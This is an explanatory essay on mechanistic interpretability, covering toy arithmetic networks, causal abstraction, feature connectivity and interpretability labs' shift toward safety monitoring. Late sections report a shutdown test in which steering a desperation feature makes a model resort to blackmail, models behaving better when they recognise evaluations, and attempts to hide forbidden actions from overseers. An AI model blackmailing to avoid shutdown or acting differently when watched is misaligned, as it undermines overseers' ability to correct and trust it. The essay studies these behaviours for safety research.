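Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP stage. For part of the training, they ran some stages in one model and the rest in the other, and trained the final predictions to match the dense model's. They then changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

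This is better evidence than similar outputs would be, because a feature found in one model predicted the effect of an intervention in the other. But it covers only two channels in a small model, and it doesn't show that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark in the same way as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would avoid building a sparse counterpart for everything a large model does.

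## How far features and structure determine each other

The earlier exclusive-or networks are hand-made, so they show only that features and structure need not determine each other. Small networks trained on arithmetic are a better test, because researchers have worked out what these networks represent and how they compute their answers.

### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and started to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

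The trained network places each number n on a circle:

n → (cos(w·n), sin(w·n)), where w = 2πk/113

It uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP stages multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, a and b, to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights turn these into a score for each possible answer c, which is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five circles. A cosine is largest at zero, so every circle gives the right answer its highest score. A wrong answer may score well on one circle but tends to score badly on others.

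This formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the real logits with it lowered the loss on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The network therefore uses the circles, which a probe alone could not have shown.

### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found the same kind of circle in the number embeddings. They also found two ways of using that circle, which they named the Clock and the Pizza.

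On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 lies at 300° and 5 at 150°. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found, adds these angles to get 450°. That is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. In coordinates, the two points are (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), and the multiplication formulas give (0, 1), the point at 90°.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is (−0.18, −0.18), at an angle of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is equivalent to 90°, so the answer is again 3. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 2, for example, is at 45°, which also doubles to 90°.

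A network can double an angle without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. If a and b now stand for the two angles, one half of the calculation is

|cos a + cos b|/2 − |sin a + sin b|/2 ≈ |cos((a − b)/2)|·cos(a + b)

The other half does the same on a circle turned by 45° and gives the sine. For 10 + 5, the result is (0, 0.26), which points in the right direction but is much shorter than the Clock's result because of the factor |cos((a − b)/2)|.

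| Sum | Angle between the two numbers | Length of the Clock's result | Length of the Pizza's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 180° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is its centre, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but numbers 29 apart come close, and their result has a length of only 0.03. A second circle with k = 2 can help, because each step around it is twice as long, so numbers 29 apart end up next to each other. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, three circles for 91.4%, and the whole network for all of them. A researcher who knew only that the network places numbers on circles could not have predicted which pairs a single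 circle would get wrong.

Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart in two ways. First, they isolated each of that network's main circles and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Second, they measured how the logits respond to small changes in each input. The Pizza algorithm averages the two inputs' embeddings, which treats them alike, and in the Pizza network the two sets of slopes were almost identical (average cosine similarity 0.99). The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the slope for one input depends on the other, and in the Clock network the similarity was only 0.33.

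The architecture influenced which algorithm a network learned. Networks that could make more use of attention, which can multiply, tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to learn it. Circular embeddings appeared in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why particular frequencies emerge in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others.

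The two algorithms share only the features in the embeddings. Their hidden layers differ, so a complete list of the features in every layer would have distinguished them, but researchers rarely have such a list for a real network. In the three-function example, even a complete list would not distinguish the functions, because the hidden layers are identical too.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 3 has remainders of 0 and 3. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split up like this, so the networks use approximate groups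 instead. In one Pizza network, the activity of neurons with a frequency of 15 repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The same pattern appears in a Clock network. This account explains what the networks have in common, but because it fits both, it can't predict that only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

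### Two explanations for one network

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on this group and concluded that the networks multiply matrices.

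Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). They call this a representation, in a different sense from the one used so far. The simplest useful one for rearrangements assigns 1 to those made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. Another uses 4×4 matrices. On Chughtai and colleagues' account, the embeddings contain ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer computes their product, and the score for each answer c is

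logit(c) = trace of ρ(a·b·c⁻¹)

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when a·b·c⁻¹ leaves every object in place, which happens when c is the right answer. With rotation matrices, the formula gives 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

The evidence looked strong. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of these two representations, and the two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%.

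In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues then described a different algorithm for the same task. On their account, the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. For example, sorting them by where they send the fifth object gives five sets of 24. If b moves object 5 to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, their combination must send object 5 to place 4. That leaves 24 possible answers, and a few more constraints of this kind leave only one.

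The evidence could fit both accounts. Suppose a network scores each possible answer by counting the objects it sends to the right place. The right answer scores 5, and an answer with two objects exchanged scores 3. The trace of the 4×4 matrix is always this count minus 1, so it is 4 for the right answer and 2 for the other. Finding the trace in the logits therefore can't show whether the hidden layer multiplied matrices or kept track of objects. The embeddings can't show this either, because whether a rearrangement sends object 5 to place 4 can be computed from its 4×4 matrix as a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant.

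In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure in the weights that both earlier explanations had missed, and combined parts of the two into a fuller explanation. They tested it by using it to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. This test is demanding because the proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took about a third as long as checking every input. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

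The study by Chughtai and colleagues also shows that a finding about one network may apply only partly to others. Networks with different random starting weights learned different representations, in a different order, even though the researchers attributed the same general method to all of them.

### Strong features and important features

The features in the arithmetic networks were real but didn't settle which computation the networks used. Features can also give a wrong impression of what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several features of each input. They designed the tasks so that the features mattered equally, and the networks learned them equally well. Even so, features that were simple to compute or learned early tended to take up more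 of the activations than complex or late ones.

Suppose a layer represents a simple feature as +3 or −3 along one direction and a complex one as +1 or −1 along another. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the simple feature accounts for 90% of the total. Later weights can compensate by multiplying the weaker signal by three, so that the output depends equally on both. But a researcher who looked for the main directions of variation would find the simple feature first and might dismiss the other as noise. The layer's activations would also look very similar to those of a layer that computes only the simple feature.

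In a later paper, *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) show how far this separation could go using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A small version of RSA, an encryption scheme that allows only multiplication, shows the principle. It encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 3 becomes 27 and 5 becomes 26. Multiplying 27 by 26 and taking the remainder again gives 9. Decryption raises 9 to the seventh power and takes the remainder, which is 15, or 3 × 5. The computer has multiplied 3 by 5, but the numbers it handled along the way were 27, 26 and 9.

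Nobody has found a trained language model that encrypts its activations, and ordinary training gives models no obvious reason to do so. But the example shows that a system's internal states need not resemble the quantities it computes with. This is less of a problem for someone who can also inspect the operations, because they can see the multiplication and the remainder being computed.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, makes a related argument about commonly used methods. A sparse autoencoder or a principal component analysis fits a compact description to the activations in one layer. How compact a description is depends partly on the data. If dogs usually appear on grass, a single "dog on grass" direction may describe a layer's activations compactly even if the next layer responds only to the dog. Chughtai and Bushnaq contrast these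 methods with ones that use information about how layers interact, such as transcoders or autoencoders trained on the model's final output. That information helps, but it isn't always enough, as Olah's absolute-value example showed.

Networks that compute the same outputs in different ways, like the two exclusive-or networks, can also differ in how easy they are to edit. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures would "breed" over many generations. The researchers then used ordinary gradient training to make other networks draw nearly the same pictures. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained copy,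 changing single weights mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

The difference matters only when someone edits a network or trains it further. The evolved networks are unusual, though, because people selected for interesting variations at every step. Language models may fall anywhere between these extremes.

### When any algorithm fits

Claims about structure also depend on assumptions about features. The clearest case is causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, because it requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. To test the map, a researcher takes the activations that represent a variable in a run on one input, patches them into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention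 accuracy.

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. Suppose a network reports whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. A proposed algorithm first computes P, the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and then combines P with x3. The network's first layer actually computes nothing and just passes on (x1, x2, x3). But a researcher could map that layer's activations as follows:

(x1, x2, x3) → (P, x1, x3)

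This map is reversible, because x1 and P together determine x2. For the input (1, 0, 0), P is 1. Setting P to 0 and converting back to activations gives (1, 1, 0), and the network then outputs "even", the same result the algorithm gives with P set to 0. Every such test succeeds, even though the map, not the layer, computes P. The test would fail if the map could only pick out one of the layer's three numbers to stand for P.

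Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps for language models with random weights, and reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task even though those models can't do the task.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a model stores a variable around a circle or in some other curved form, researchers using a linear map may miss it and reject the right algorithm. With a more flexible map, they may accept the wrong one. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose the right amount of flexibility. Méloux and colleagues suggested using causal abstraction to narrow down competing circuits, but how well this works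 depends on how well the assumption about features holds.

Defining a circuit raises a similar difficulty. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how circuits survive or disappear during training, but came to think that deciding what counts as a circuit was the harder problem. The essay argues that the field lacks a clear account of what kinds of computational objects a network contains.

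### Interpreting a feature by its connections

Researchers can still start on one question before settling the other. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic reported in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's outgoing connections can help predict its effects. They began with two cross-layer transcoder features, A and B, that seemed almost identical. Both activated on "green" when someone asked the model for the colour of grass, and both directly promoted words related to green. Inhibiting B changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting A changed nothing.

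To see why, the researchers looked at which later features each one affects. Raw virtual weights are misleading here because many are interference, so they used a measure called TWERA, which adjusts each weight for how often the two features are active together:

TWERA = w(s→t) · E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is an average over many texts. Two features that are never active together get a value of zero, no matter how large the weight between them is.

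Feature B led to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". Feature A led to features for the codes that represent colours in software. If that is feature A's role, inhibiting it should change answers about these codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

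| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts that activate a feature, the usual basis for its label, were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped more than the promoted words did, but the best score is still far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample. The groups were also deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show that ordinary labels are usually this uninformative.

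The same method helped in a safety test with an invented scenario, in which a model learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the rest led to features about discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. A monitor that gave all these features equal weight would therefore mostly track discussion of desperation.

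### What each kind of knowledge is for

Some practical tasks need very little knowledge of structure. Detecting that a model is in a certain state requires only a reliable indicator of that state in its activations, and simple probes are often the best way to find one when labelled examples are available. When nobody knows what to look for, describing the activations in words can help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

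The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description could be wrong. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that these models can hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with independent methods. Even a correct description shows only that the model represented the test, not that this representation affected its behaviour.

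An intervention can answer that narrower question. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this with one direction and a measurement of the output, without knowing how the model recognised the tests or how recognition led to better behaviour.

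In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this case to explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal. It regretted spending much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations without knowing how much reconstruction error was acceptable. It had learned more from practical tests, such as its comparison of probes for detecting harmful requests.

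A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that the team has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

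Unlike detecting a harmful act, finding its cause requires interventions and, as the experiment with similar features suggests, some knowledge of what a feature connects to. But a partial circuit for one transcript may be enough, because the investigation concerns a single event.

Editing a network also requires knowing what else the edit will change. A direction that changes the intended answer may also feed into many other computations. For example, inhibiting the colour-code feature would also affect the model's response to a later request for help with a web page. VPD's hand edit worked because the researchers knew what one small piece of the network read and wrote, but they had chosen a favourable case.

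Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input depends most on structure. The formula for the Pizza algorithm identifies the pairs of numbers that a single circle will confuse, including untested pairs. Researchers also used the circuit for closing brackets in a sparse model to predict failures on long lists. A feature's label can't support such predictions, because it summarises inputs on which the feature has already been observed.

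This is the main argument for continuing to look for full mechanisms, and neither laboratory has dismissed it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that ambitious reverse-engineering isn't useless and shouldn't stop, although near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. Sharkey and colleagues also cite greater assurance about how AI systems behave as a reason to study their mechanisms. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that researchers can identify the most valuable work by predicting its uses, since Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would change. That is a good reason for some people to do open-ended research, but it doesn't show that the search for full mechanisms will succeed.

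Cammarata argues that success is more likely than it seemed. If a network's neurons are mostly legible, researchers can study their connections directly, without training a second model to untangle them, and can use AI agents to run experiments on a scale people could not manage. That would make the labour manageable, but researchers would still have to explain how the many circuits they had tested interact.

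The proofs by Wu and colleagues show that a sufficiently complete explanation can provide a guarantee that covers every input. Their networks had only 14,400 possible inputs, so a computer could also have checked them all. A guarantee would be far more useful for a language model, where checking every input is impossible, but it would require an explanation of a far larger network.
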